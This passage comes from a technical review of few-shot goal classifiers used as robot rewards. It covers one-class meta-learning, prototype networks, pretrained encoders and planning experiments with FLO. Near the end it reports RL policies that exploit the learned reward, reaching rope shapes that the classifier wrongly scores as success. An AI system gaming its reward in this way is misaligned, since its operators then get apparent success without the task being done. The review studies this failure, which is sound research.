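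One test used digits in 56 settings that combined different background colours, rotations and sizes. An ordinary classifier was 83.9% accurate in the settings it had trained on and 13.5% accurate in new ones, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. With one example of a single digit from the new setting, the one-class method averaged 82.9% over all ten digits, compared with 35.6% for standard MAML. With three examples, the one-class method averaged 88.4% and MAML 38.4%. In a second test, on vibration data from pumps, an ordinary classifier was 82.2% accurate in new settings, MAML 84.3% and the one-class method 92.8%.

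An image of a 3 on a rotated blue background shows how the other digits will look in that setting. Similarly, photographs of successes might help a goal classifier recognise failures in the same kitchen. But the digit task is easier in one respect, because the classes never change and the model has already learned to recognise each digit. A few-shot goal classifier has to learn the goal and adjust to the setting from the same five images.

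### Comparing distances instead of taking a gradient step

A classifier can also avoid the push towards "success" by not taking gradient steps on the positives at all. Prototype methods train a network that turns each image into a vector of features $z$, and average the vectors of the positives to get a prototype,

$$c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=1}^{K} z_n.$$

A new image counts as a success if its vector is close enough to $c$. The difficulty is deciding what "close enough" means without any negatives. Kruspe (2019), in *One-Way Prototypical Networks*, adds a "null class" that stands for everything else and places it at the origin of the feature space. Batch normalisation in the last layer keeps the features centred there. The image is a success if it is closer to the prototype than to the origin:

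$$\lVert z-c\rVert^2 < \lVert z\rVert^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad z\cdot c > \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert c\rVert^2.$$

This is a linear classifier with weights $c$ and a threshold determined by the positives alone. With the positives at $x=+1$, the threshold is at $x=0.5$, so both encodings of failure in the earlier example give the right answer, and adding identical positives does not change the classifier. The method fails if the positives' average vector lies near the origin, because the prototype then nearly coincides with the null class.

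Kruspe compared this with a prototype network that also received random negatives. On miniImageNet, replacing the negatives with the null class raised accuracy from 59% to 64% with one example and from 74% to 80% with 20. A few random negatives represent "everything else" poorly, so a fixed point did better. This advantage did not always hold on unfamiliar images. When networks trained on Omniglot classified MNIST digits from 19 positives, the version with negatives reached 88.3% and the null-class version 79.6%. Batch normalisation had centred the features for Omniglot, so the origin was presumably no longer a good stand-in for everything else.

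Goals also differ in how much their successful outcomes vary. "Fork in the cup" allows fewer arrangements than "fork to the right of the plate", but a prototype is only an average and doesn't capture this spread. Kruspe also tried fitting a normal distribution to the positive examples, which should capture it. This version needed about five examples to work at all, and it did slightly better than plain averaging only on Omniglot with 15 or more examples.

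Dahia and Pamplona Segundo started with a more elaborate method, Meta SVDD, which finds the smallest sphere that contains the positives' feature vectors. The outer loop trains the features so that distance from the sphere's centre separates successes from failures. Finding the centre requires solving an optimisation problem for each task. When they used the plain average of the vectors instead, accuracy with five positives was about the same on Omniglot (94.7% against 94.3%) and higher on CIFAR-FS, a set of small colour photographs (67.7% against 65.0%). They conclude that learning good features may matter more than the choice of one-class algorithm. Doubling the number of positives at test time made no significant difference to either method.

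Neither version worked on miniImageNet, where validation accuracy never rose above 50%. Frikha and colleagues got much better results there with their own implementation of Kruspe's method, which suggests that the null class helps. They compared it with three gradient-trained methods, again using 2 and 10 positives. FC100 is another set of small photographs, with less similarity between training and test classes:

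| Method | miniImageNet | CIFAR-FS | FC100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC-MAML | 69.1 / 76.2 | 70.0 / 79.1 | 59.9 / 65.5 |
| One-class Meta-SGD | 69.6 / 75.8 | 71.4 / 77.8 | 60.3 / 64.3 |
| One-class MetaOptNet | 51.8 / 67.4 | 56.3 / 75.5 | 52.2 / 59.9 |
| One-way prototypes | 67.0 / 74.4 | 70.9 / 76.7 | 56.9 / 62.1 |

The OC-MAML paper reports that its method significantly outperforms prototypes on all three datasets. But the largest gap is 3.4 points, and prototypes are slightly ahead on CIFAR-FS with two positive examples. This is a modest gain for a method that needs second derivatives.

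They attribute OC-MAML's advantage to adapting its features to each new task, which prototypes and MetaOptNet (which fits a one-class SVM to fixed features) do not do. This explanation is doubtful because, in their preliminary tests on miniImageNet and Omniglot, adapting only the last layer worked about as well as adapting the whole network. If fixed features are good enough, the advantage may come from the last layer's learned starting point, including the bias. They also expect adapting only the last layer to run about 1.7 times faster.

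Meta-SGD learns a separate inner step size for each parameter as well as the starting point. With positive-only support sets, it learned negative step sizes for some parameters, so their updates increased the loss on the positive examples, and Frikha and colleagues had to restrict the step sizes to between 0 and 1. In the two-parameter example, a step size of zero for the bias would already be enough to keep a failure's score low. Starting from $b=-3$, the success would score 0.85 and a failure at $x=0$ would stay at 0.05.

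### Networks that read the successes as input

A third approach gives a network both the positive examples and the image to classify, and trains it to output the classification directly. A recurrent network would serve as FLO's learner $f_L$ in this way.

Such a network takes no gradient step on the positives, so no update pushes its answers towards "success". It could in principle learn to compare images with an average, or to become stricter when the positives all look alike. But it has to learn the whole procedure from the meta-training tasks, and FLO's arrangement data has only 122. *Learning to Learn with Gradients* (Finn, 2018) describes such networks as expressive but potentially difficult and inefficient to train, because they have no learning procedure built in.

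Finn's talk compared MAML with two such methods on handwritten characters and on fitting sine curves. MAML's performance declined less as the tasks became less similar to those seen in training. Gradient descent is at least still a sensible way to learn an unfamiliar task. This argument is weaker when there are only positive examples, because gradient descent on them is sensible only from a well-chosen starting point.

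In a related design, the network outputs a classifier instead of an answer. Frikha and colleagues describe CLEAR, a 2018 system that takes the features of one positive image and predicts the SVM decision boundary for that class. They object that it relies on very large labelled image collections and a pretrained feature extractor, which are unavailable for data such as sensor readings. Both are easy to get for camera images.

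The evidence doesn't show which approach is best for goal classifiers. Xie and colleagues compared FLO with distances to goal images but not with another meta-learner, and the comparisons above concern what is in a picture, not how objects are arranged. Prototypes seem like the natural first choice because they are simple and lose little accuracy on these benchmarks.

### How people learn from positives

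People learn new concepts from positive examples all the time, although the examples never determine the concept completely. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined hearing the word "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. It could mean rabbit, animal, food or this particular rabbit. Jia, Abbott and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Concept Learning*, observed that the computer vision methods of the time typically failed to find the right level of generality from a few examples.

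Grant, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Learning deep taxonomic priors for concept learning from few positive examples*, describe a Bayesian account of how people do it. Suppose the examples are random draws from the concept. If a candidate concept $h$ covers $|h|$ possible images, the probability of drawing a particular set of $K$ examples from it is

$$P(o_1,\dots,o_K \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^{K}}.$$

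A concept ten times as broad therefore makes the same five examples 100,000 times less likely. "Everything is a success" is the broadest concept, so under this assumption, positive examples alone are strong evidence against it. Earlier experiments that the paper reviews fit this account. After seeing one picture of a Dalmatian labelled with a new word, people extend the word to other breeds of dog. After several examples, they extend it only to the most specific category that contains all the examples.

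Grant and colleagues tested this with 900 participants, who each completed eight trials. In each trial, participants saw five images of a concept, such as five Dalmatians, five dogs of various breeds, or five different animals. They then picked more instances of the concept from 24 images, 16 of which were unrelated to it. Participants chose fewer images as the match to the examples became more distant, and they generalised more broadly when the examples were more varied.

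The researchers then trained a network with MAML, using positive examples in the inner loop and equal numbers of positive and negative examples in the outer loop. One version learned only the most specific categories in a large image collection, and another learned categories at every level of generality. Like people, the second version generalised more broadly when the examples were more varied, even for kinds of objects absent from its training. The first version generalised the same way whatever examples it received.

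FLO's arrangement tasks are each about two particular objects, so they resemble the training that used only specific categories. If a user photographs five different forks beside five different plates, nothing in that training teaches the classifier to infer from the variety that the user means "any fork". Adding some broader tasks to meta-training, such as "any piece of cutlery to the right of any plate", might teach it to make that inference.

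Given only Dalmatians, even the better network extended the concept to other animals more readily than people did. Grant and colleagues point out that they built in no preference for simple concepts and no sensitivity to the number of examples. FLO's update is sensitive to that number, but in the two-parameter example more positives widened the concept when they should have narrowed it.

Training may be able to instill the preference. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) used meta-learning to transfer the prior of a Bayesian concept-learning model to a neural network, by training the network on concepts drawn from that prior. For goal classifiers, this would mean choosing meta-training tasks so that goals of each breadth appear about as often as users are likely to ask for them.

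## What pretrained visual features contribute

A goal classifier turns an image into features and then decides from those features whether the task is complete. Five photographs can change how it makes that decision, but the features have to come from earlier training. If the features also account for most of a few-shot classifier's accuracy, an existing network trained on millions of photographs could replace much of the meta-training.

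### FLO's network

For real photographs, Xie and colleagues used a very small network, with about 23,000 parameters. It has three convolutional layers, each with 32 filters of size 3×3. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern appears in the input. A spatial soft-argmax reduces each map from the third layer to a single point in the image. A layer of 50 units and an output layer then turn these 32 points into a probability.

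Only FLO's first layer is pretrained. Its 864 filter weights start from those of VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled images. The first layers of such networks mostly detect edges and patches of colour, so FLO had to learn everything specific to cutlery and crockery from the 5,490 meta-training images.

The soft-argmax works in two steps. If $a_c(i,j)$ is the value of feature map $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$, then

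$$p_c(i,j)=\frac{e^{a_c(i,j)}}{\sum_{i',j'}e^{a_c(i',j')}},\qquad \bar{x}_c=\sum_{i,j}p_c(i,j)\,x_j,\qquad \bar{y}_c=\sum_{i,j}p_c(i,j)\,y_i.$$

The first step turns the map into weights that add up to 1 and are largest where the map peaks. The second step uses those weights to average the horizontal positions $x_j$ and the vertical positions $y_i$. If the map responds to forks, these averages are the fork's coordinates.

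Coordinates make goals about relative position simple to express. "Fork to the right of the plate" becomes $\bar{x}_{\text{fork}}-\bar{x}_{\text{plate}}>0$, a linear inequality in two numbers. Sliding both objects across the table together leaves the difference unchanged. The arm's coordinates are separate inputs, so the classifier can give them zero weight. If the network passed on the whole grid instead, the next layer would need a separate weight for every place the fork could be, and meta-training would have to get each one right.

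The networks for the simulated tasks pass on the whole grid, using 16 filters per layer and three fully connected layers. Xie and colleagues don't say why, but coordinates seem less suitable for these tasks. A few points describe a rope's shape poorly, and they don't show how large an object looks, which is the main clue to whether the robot is close enough to it.

The soft-argmax can also return misleading positions in tabletop scenes. With two forks in view, it can return an empty point between them. With no fork in view, the map is nearly flat, and the result is roughly the centre of the image because the weights must still add up to 1. Xie and colleagues found that unfamiliar distractor objects were the most common cause of failure, which fits this explanation, although they suggest fixing the problem with more varied training images.

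Their experiments compare FLO with distances to goal images. The two methods differ in both their features and how they learn from the examples, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. Researchers have studied this question much more closely in few-shot image classification.

### How much the update changes

Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, asked whether MAML works because its starting point lets the whole network change quickly, or because the starting point already contains good features. They trained a network with four convolutional layers on miniImageNet and then prevented parts of it from adapting to new tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent on tasks with five classes:

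| What adapts to the new task | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| The whole network (MAML) | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| Only the last layer, after normal MAML training | 46.3 | 61.0 |
| Only the last layer, in meta-training too (ANIL) | 46.7 | 61.5 |
| Nothing (NIL) | 48.0 | 62.2 |

NIL discards the last layer after training. It compares a new image's features with those of the support images and favours the classes of the most similar support images. NIL performed about as well as adapting the whole network. The researchers also measured how similar each layer's output was before and after adaptation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The convolutional layers scored above 0.9 and the last layer below 0.5. They concluded that MAML succeeds mainly by reusing features.

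Frikha and colleagues saw much the same with positive examples alone, when they adapted only the last layer. In that case, the change that one gradient step makes to another image's logit takes a simple form, which shows why the features matter so much. If $\phi(o)$ stands for the features of image $o$, and the $K$ successes all start with about the same probability $p$, the logit of a new image $o'$ changes by about

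$$\Delta z(o')=\alpha K(1-p)\big(\bar{\phi}\cdot\phi(o')+1\big),$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average of their features. The update therefore compares the new image with an average success, much as a prototype classifier does. If a failure's features resemble the average success, the update raises its score by about as much as a real success's score, whatever the step size.

The way a network is trained still matters. Raghu and colleagues also trained the same network in other ways and tested the features with NIL. With five examples per class, MAML's features gave 61.5% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for features from ordinary classification of all the training classes and 43.2% for a network with random weights. Meta-training therefore produced better features, even though the update at test time contributed little.

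The worst result, 34.2%, came from training one network on all the tasks at once without adapting it to any of them. The meaning of each output changed from task to task, so the network received contradictory labels. Goal classifiers have the same problem, because the same photograph can show success at one task and failure at another.

Feature reuse may also work less well when the new task is unlike the old ones. *Meta-ticket* (2022) points out that a method called BOIL outperforms both MAML and ANIL when the test images come from a different dataset. BOIL adapts the features and leaves the last layer fixed, which is the opposite of what ANIL does.

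### Simple classifiers on good features

If the update does little, the network may not need meta-training. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary classifier on all the training classes, froze its features and fitted a new last layer to the few examples of each new task. With a four-layer network and five examples per class, this baseline reached 62.5% accuracy on miniImageNet, while MAML reached 62.7%. A version of the baseline that classifies by the angle between feature vectors reached 66.4%, close to the best meta-learning method in the comparison (66.6%).

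Earlier comparisons had underestimated the baseline because they trained it without data augmentation (randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the training images). Without augmentation, Chen and colleagues' baseline fell to 54.5%, almost exactly what Raghu and colleagues measured for ordinary classification. A difference in augmentation might therefore explain part of the advantage Raghu and colleagues found for MAML's features, but the two studies also used different last layers, which weakens this evidence.

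On a dataset of bird species, the angle-based baseline again beat MAML, 79.3% to 75.8%, but the plain baseline reached only 64.2%. Deeper networks closed most of that gap. When networks trained on miniImageNet were tested on the birds, the plain baseline beat every meta-learning method.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, took this further with a larger network, a 12-layer ResNet. They trained it on a single classification problem that combined all the meta-training tasks, then froze its features and fitted logistic regression to each new task. With five examples per class, this simple method reached 79.6% accuracy on miniImageNet and 84.4% on a larger benchmark, compared with 78.6% and 81.6% for MetaOptNet, a meta-learning method that used the same kind of network. With one example per class, it was slightly behind MetaOptNet on miniImageNet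 (62.0% against 62.6%).

Training a second copy of the network to imitate the first raised the five-example result on miniImageNet to 82.1%. Features learned without labels did about as well as those learned with them. MAML's lower score of 63.1% in the paper's results table comes from a much smaller network, so it is weak evidence about the method itself.

Miranda and colleagues tried to compare MAML and pretraining more fairly by using the same network and optimiser for both and training every model until it stopped improving. The average difference was tiny, but differences on individual datasets were large. MAML was ahead on birds and pretraining on textures, each by about one standard deviation of accuracy across few-shot tasks. Selva and colleagues found that the link between diverse training data and accuracy was strongest for full MAML with ten inner steps, which might mean that meta-learning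 makes better use of varied data. Neither study gives a rule for predicting which approach will do better on a new kind of task.

In all these experiments, "pretraining" meant ordinary training on the benchmark's own training classes. Roboticists today face a different practical choice because they can download a network trained on hundreds of millions of images.

### With today's pretrained networks

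Much current work starts from a frozen general-purpose encoder and fits a simple model to its features. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests simple classifiers on eight encoders trained on captioned images, using eleven datasets with 1 to 16 images per class, and concludes that such classifiers are enough. It uses the same training settings for all eleven datasets, while most of the methods it compares against were tuned separately for each dataset or on extra labelled images.

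Adapting the features can still help. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) reports that, on average over ten datasets, a linear classifier on frozen features reached 77.2% accuracy, while adapting the whole network reached 81.0%. The gain was 0.4 points on flowers, 6.1 on satellite images, 8.1 on quick line drawings and 8.4 on diseased plants. Frozen features seem to do best on photographs of the kind common on the internet.

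Adapting only the network's bias terms worked as well as adapting the whole network, with an average of 81.2%. This is encouraging because it changes so few parameters, but these tasks included examples of every class. A network trained only on successes can fit them by classifying everything as success, and raising a bias is the easiest way to do that. A goal classifier would therefore need meta-training or some negative examples to make bias-only adaptation safe.

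Meta-learning can also train only the part that reads the examples and leave the encoder alone. Fifty, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Context-Aware Meta-Learning*, built a system that classifies images in one pass, without any gradient steps on the new task:

1. A frozen encoder, CLIP, turns each support image and the image to be classified into a feature vector. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions.
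2. The system attaches a vector for the class label to each support image's features. The label vectors all have the same length and are as far apart in angle as possible, so no two classes are more alike than any others. The unlabelled image gets a learned vector that stands for "unknown".
3. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, processes all the vectors together. The order of the examples makes no difference.
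4. A small network reads the transformer's output for the unlabelled image and predicts its class.

The transformer learned this procedure from few-shot tasks built from four large image collections, which covered everyday objects, fungi and art. Fifty and colleagues then tested it on 11 benchmarks without further training. It matched or beat the main comparison method, P>M>F, on 8 of them, even though P>M>F first trains on each benchmark's training set.

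The table shows accuracy in percent on five of the benchmarks, with one and five examples per class. All tasks have five classes, so guessing gives 20%.

| Benchmark | Prototypes on frozen CLIP features | Context-Aware Meta-Learning | P>M>F |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 85.3 / 96.0 | 96.2 / 98.6 | 95.3 / 98.4 |
| Bird species | 87.0 / 97.1 | 91.8 / 97.1 | 92.3 / 97.0 |
| CIFAR-FS | 57.7 / 81.0 | 70.8 / 85.5 | 84.3 / 92.2 |
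| Aircraft models | 62.4 / 82.0 | 63.3 / 79.1 | 79.8 / 89.3 |
| Chest X-rays | 22.7 / 25.8 | 21.5 / 22.2 | 27.0 / 32.1 |

The first two columns use the same kind of encoder, so comparing them gives the best estimate of what the meta-learned part adds. With one example, it adds 11 points on miniImageNet and 13 on CIFAR-FS. With five, it adds 3 and 5, and results on aircraft get slightly worse. A user who supplies five photographs might therefore gain little from the meta-learned part, at least for recognising kinds of object.

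The pretrained features limit performance on the harder benchmarks. On chest X-rays, the system barely beats guessing. Fifty and colleagues suspect that CLIP separates specialised classes poorly because captions seldom include details such as an aeroplane's model. Replacing CLIP with a larger encoder raised the five-example result on aircraft from 79.1% to 92.1%.

Training the encoder further on a moderate amount of data can reduce accuracy on some tasks. When Fifty and colleagues let a prototype method update CLIP during training, the method's accuracy rose slightly on miniImageNet but fell from 82.0% to 52.5% on aircraft. The four training collections were much larger than FLO's arrangement data, so letting 122 tabletop tasks change a pretrained encoder would be risky.

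One of their examples resembles goal inference. The support images show different subjects in different artistic media. If the new image is embroidery, the sensible grouping is by medium, but CLIP's features place it nearest to an oil painting. Methods that only compare frozen features therefore misclassify it. The transformer processes all the images together and groups it with the other embroidery. A goal classifier has to do something similar. If it only compares frozen features, the closest match to a fork to the right of a plate is probably another picture of the same fork and plate, even if the fork is now on the left.

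### The classifiers roboticists use now

Robot learning systems that train a separate classifier for each task still use small networks. HIL-SERL, built by Luo and colleagues, processes camera images with a 10-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite its lightweight ResNet classifier as an example of the simple success rewards widely used on real robots. *SymmGrid* (2026) still uses HIL-SERL's predecessor, *SERL* (2024), as its baseline. SERL's classifier learns from positive and negative examples, and the robot receives a reward when the predicted probability is at least 0.5.

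Luo and colleagues help the small network by choosing cameras to suit each task, often including one on the robot's wrist, and by cropping the images to the area of interest before shrinking them to 128×128 pixels. Cropping removes distractors and much of the background, so a person supplies some of the knowledge that FLO has to learn from randomly placed arms and objects.

With about 1,200 labelled images, the classifier can also learn which features to ignore. A few-shot classifier depends much more on what the pretrained features already emphasise.

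### What pretrained features can miss

**Exact positions.** Many image-classification networks, including the one Tian and colleagues used, end by averaging each feature map over the whole image:

$$\phi_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}a_c(i,j),$$

where $N$ is the number of positions in the map. Moving a fork from one side of the plate to the other leaves the average of a "fork" map almost unchanged. A deep filter can respond to a whole arrangement, such as a fork beside a plate, so some information about position does survive. But the soft-argmax reports position directly, and averaging is designed to discard it. A classifier that reads the grid before the averaging step avoids this particular loss.

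Data augmentation can do similar damage. Chen and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both flip images at random during training, which is harmless for recognising dogs but teaches the network to treat left and right alike. Flipping the user's photographs would be worse. If the goal is a fork to the right of a plate, flipping a photograph of success turns it into one of failure. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* represents each support image by ten random crops and flips, so a goal classifier should not copy that part of the method.

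For detecting small displacements, the camera and the crop may matter more than the choice of encoder. If a 128×128 image covers 50 cm of table, each pixel covers about 4 mm. A standard ResNet shrinks the image by a factor of 32, which leaves a 4×4 grid whose cells are about 12 cm wide. The cells retain some finer detail, but a 2 mm gap may not show up even in the original pixels. Cropping to a 10 cm area, still at 128×128, reduces the width of a pixel to about 0.8 mm.

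A gripper that touches a cup and one that stops just short of it can look identical from above. In one of Luo and colleagues' tasks, a memory card has to be fully in its slot without triggering the lock, and these two states differ much more in force than in appearance. *SERL* uses the gripper's position to compute the reward for inserting a circuit-board component, assuming that the gripper holds the part rigidly, and uses image classifiers for routing a cable and moving an object between bins. Xie and colleagues note that goal classifiers could in principle use sensors other than cameras, and force sensing seems the obvious addition for detecting contact.

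When the arm completely hides an object, any encoder can at best infer it from what remains visible. Liu and colleagues therefore search the whole attempt for the frame that most resembles a generated image of success, instead of judging the last frame, in which the arm may block the view.

A robot arm can mislead a pretrained model even when it doesn't block the view. Liu and colleagues tested a frozen vision-language model on unobstructed images of a tap-closing task. The model recognised all the successes when the arm's pose was close to that in expert recordings, but only 20% when the pose was very different. This test covered one task and one model, so the exact figure may not carry over, but it suggests that large-scale pretraining hasn't removed the need to teach a classifier to ignore the arm.

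### A relation that ordinary training failed to teach

*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (Gupta, Rane and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence here that the training method can matter as much as the network. The network has to classify the two shapes in each image as the same or different. Each of the ten tasks uses a different kind of shape, such as arrows, irregular polygons or coloured figures.

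The researchers first trained networks with two, four and six convolutional layers in the ordinary way on all ten tasks. Accuracy stayed close to 50%, which is chance, on most tasks. The main exceptions were the two-layer network's scores of 99% on one task and 80% on another. The researchers then trained the same networks with MAML on the same images, about 100,000 in all, and the six-layer network became almost perfect on all ten tasks.

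The model that Gupta and colleagues meta-trained could also apply the relation to new shapes. They left each of ten kinds of shape out of meta-training in turn and tested the model on it. Accuracy was about 95% for seven kinds and lower, but still above chance, for the other three. In an earlier study, much larger ResNets pretrained on ImageNet had scored at chance on the hardest kind.

Their explanation is that the angles of a particular polygon in the support set rarely help on the query set, while whether shapes are the same always does. MAML therefore trains the model to use this relation rather than the details of the shapes, much as it trains FLO to ignore the arm.

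The comparison favours MAML in one respect. Before each test, the meta-trained networks could adapt to 4 to 10 labelled images, half showing identical shapes and half showing different ones. The ordinary networks had no such examples, so it is unclear whether MAML produced better features or a better update. Freezing the convolutional layers at test time, as Raghu and colleagues did, would help to separate the two.

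Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that recent vision transformers with large-scale pretraining can learn a general form of the same-different relation. A small network may therefore need meta-learning to learn a relation that a large pretrained network can learn without it. It is uncertain whether this extends to "to the right of", because sameness doesn't depend on which object is where and doesn't change when the image is flipped.

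For a new goal classifier, the evidence favours freezing a strong encoder, using features that still contain positional information, and meta-training a small network on them with object-arrangement tasks. The encoder would already recognise the objects, so the small network would learn which relations between them matter. A prototype classifier on the same features is the first baseline to compare it with, since this simpler method is often nearly as accurate with five examples.

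## Using the classifier as a reward: results and exploitation

A few-shot classifier that is accurate on a test set may still make a poor reward. Researchers choose the test images, whereas a robot that learns or plans with the classifier searches for whatever scores highest, which can include failures that the classifier mistakes for successes.

### From a probability to a reward

Once FLO has adapted to five photographs of a new task $j$, it has a classifier $g_j$, and the simplest reward is the probability $g_j(o)$ itself. Xie and colleagues found that this worked reasonably well. But the network's probabilities are not always well calibrated, so images that score 0.6 may show successes much less than 60% of the time. They therefore give a reward only for confident predictions:

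$$r(o)=\begin{cases} g_j(o) & \text{if } g_j(o)\ge \eta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Cross-validation on a set of validation tasks sets the threshold $\eta$, so the user doesn't have to. If $\eta$ were 0.8, images scoring 0.02, 0.3 and 0.95 would earn rewards of 0, 0 and 0.95.

The threshold hides progress toward the goal. Singh and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability as the reward, which often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal. Going from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to that reward, as much as going from 0.1 to 1. Under FLO's rule, the first improvement adds nothing, so the robot gets no guidance until it happens to reach a state that the classifier confidently labels a success. But the difference between 0.001 and 0.01 may be noise, and the logarithmic reward still rises by 2.3.

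It also matters how rewards add up over an attempt. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, treat success as an event and let the user choose between two goals. The robot can aim to make the event happen at every step, in which case the log-probabilities simply add up. Or it can aim to make the event happen at least once. If $p_t$ is the probability of success at step $t$, and $Q_t$ is the log-probability of at least one success from step $t$ onwards, then for a fixed sequence of steps

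$$Q_t=\log\big(p_t+(1-p_t)\,e^{Q_{t+1}}\big).$$

The event either happens now or has to happen later. With two steps left and a 0.5 probability of success at each, the chance of at least one success is 0.75, and the chance of success at both is 0.25.

In a test on a simulated running robot, the two goals led to almost the same average distance from the target, but the closest approach was 0.97 with the at-least-once goal and 2.01 with the every-step goal, which penalises each moment away from the target. FLO uses an ordinary sum of rewards, so a robot earns the most by reaching the goal early and staying there. This suits a task like placing a fork beside a plate, where the fork should stay in position.

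### Planning with predicted images

For tasks with real objects, Xie and colleagues combined the classifier with a planner based on video prediction. Ebert and colleagues trained their video model on 20,000 recordings of a robot pushing objects and 15,000 in which it could also grasp them. The robot collected these unlabeled recordings by itself. The same video model can therefore work for every goal, and only the classifier has to change.

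The planner chooses actions with the cross-entropy method, a search procedure that has nothing to do with the classifier's cross-entropy loss:

1. Draw many action sequences at random from a normal distribution, rejecting any action outside the permitted range.
2. Predict the images that each sequence would produce.
3. Score the predicted images with the goal classifier and add up each sequence's rewards.
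4. Fit a new normal distribution to the few best sequences, draw a fresh batch from it, and repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.
5. Execute the first action of the best sequence, take a new photograph and start again.

The limit in step 1 matters because the video model's predictions are reliable only for actions like those in its training data. Without the limit, the search could choose a motion for which the model wrongly predicts a perfect result.

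The classifier's task is harder here than in meta-training because it was trained on photographs and now must classify generated images, in which objects may be blurred or slightly out of place. The threshold also causes trouble when the goal is far away. Ebert and colleagues' model predicts 13 images ahead, and if no candidate comes close to success within that horizon, they all score zero and the planner cannot rank them.

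A different cost function in the same paper avoids the problem. The user clicks on an object and on its destination, and the cost is the expected distance between them, which falls with every step in the right direction. Ebert and colleagues recommend this cost for moving an object to an exact place, and the classifier for goals about relative position. They didn't compare the two methods directly, because the user has to provide different information for each.

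### Chaining goals

Setting a table involves several relations, such as "fork to the right of the plate" and "cup behind the plate". Xie and colleagues ask for a few success examples of each, and FLO infers a separate classifier for each goal. The robot works on the first goal until the output of that goal's classifier indicates success, then switches to the second.

This reuses what the network has learned about pairs of objects, so nobody has to collect meta-training data for whole table settings. But errors accumulate. If the robot achieved each goal 70% of the time, independently, it would achieve two in a row 49% of the time and three 34%. A false positive on the first goal makes the robot move on too early, while a false negative keeps it working on a goal it has already reached. The procedure also doesn't go back to the first goal, so if the robot knocked the fork out of place while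 moving the cup, the fork would stay there. Running all the classifiers again at the end would catch some of these cases.

### Arranging real objects

The arrangement experiment used a Sawyer, a one-armed robot, and 20 tasks made from 10 pairs of objects, none of them seen in meta-training. The robot had to push one object until it lay in a given compass direction, out of eight, from the other. Ebert and colleagues, who report the same experiment, counted a task as complete if more than half of the object was correctly positioned. The three settings were two objects alone, two objects among distractors, and two goals in sequence.

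FLO did substantially better on average than measuring distance to the nearest example, whether in pixels or in autoencoder features. To find out why FLO failed, Xie and colleagues attributed a failure to the classifier if it scored a failed final image as a success or rejected a correct plan. They attributed all other failures to the planner, such as when a plan looked successful in the predicted video but didn't work on the table.

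The planner was responsible for about half of the failures on single goals. From this, Xie and colleagues estimate that the planner could achieve at least 85% of the tasks with a suitable measure of success. Those two figures imply FLO's own success rate. If it is $s$, then

$$s+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-s)=0.85,$$

which gives $s=0.70$, or 14 tasks in 20. With so few tasks, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%.

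The 85% is less certain than "at least" suggests, because it assumes that the planner would have succeeded in every trial where the classifier was at fault. In those trials the planner was working toward the wrong target, so they don't show whether it could have reached the right one. The rule may also attribute too many failures to the planner. When the thresholded reward is zero for every candidate, the search fails because it has nothing to guide it, but the rule still counts this as a planner failure. Still, a perfect classifier clearly wouldn't have prevented every failure.

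The distance-based methods mostly failed by matching the position of the arm, which is the usual failure with goal images. Videos on the UC Berkeley project's website also show them copying an object's absolute position. In one task, the robot pushes a blue bowl to where it was in an example photograph, which doesn't achieve the required relation to the other object. In another, the robot using pixel distance moves its arm to match the example and happens to complete the task on the way. The success rates of distance-based methods therefore include some accidental successes.

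### Shaping a rope and finding an object

The other two experiments used reinforcement learning in simulation. In the first, a gripper had to pull a rope of pearls into the shape shown in five images. Xie and colleagues tested 30 shapes and optimised the policy with the cross-entropy method. They measured error by aligning the centres of the final and target ropes, then averaging the distance between corresponding pearls. To show how well the optimiser could do with a perfect signal, they also trained an "oracle" policy with this distance as its reward.

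In the second, an agent in VizDoom had to find a particular object. Each attempt lasted 30 steps, and at each step the agent could move forward, turn left or right, or do nothing. A deep Q-network, which learns to estimate the future reward of each action, trained on 50,000 steps for each task. The policy received the agent's position and orientation as input, so only the reward depended on interpreting images. A person counted a trial as a success if the target ever appeared in the lower third of the view. There were nine tasks with five trials each.

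| Reward | Rope: median distance (middle half of tasks) | Navigation: success in 45 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 0.54 (0.34–0.70) | 33.0% |
| Autoencoder distance | 0.59 (0.50–0.69) | 44.0% |
| FLO | 0.27 (0.18–0.34) | 77.8% |
| True distance (oracle) | 0.16 (0.13–0.23) | – |

On the rope tasks, FLO had half the error of pixel distance and closed about 70% of the gap to the oracle. The oracle's reward was exact, so its error of 0.16 comes from the optimiser. Some of FLO's advantage comes from how the researchers defined the problem. Where the rope lies doesn't affect the evaluation, and FLO learned to disregard it from the meta-training data, but it always affects pixel distance.

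In navigation, FLO's figure corresponds to 35 successes, against roughly 20 and 15 for the other two. That difference would be too large to be chance if the trials were independent. But the five trials of each task share a goal, so they aren't fully independent, and nine goals is a small sample.

In most of the rope tasks that went badly, the optimiser raised FLO's reward but the rope was still in the wrong shape. The policy had exploited the reward by finding shapes that the classifier wrongly labelled as the goal. When optimisation fails, by contrast, the learned reward stays low as well. The two failures are easy to tell apart with a true measure of success, but people who use a goal classifier generally don't have one.

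### How search finds the classifier's mistakes

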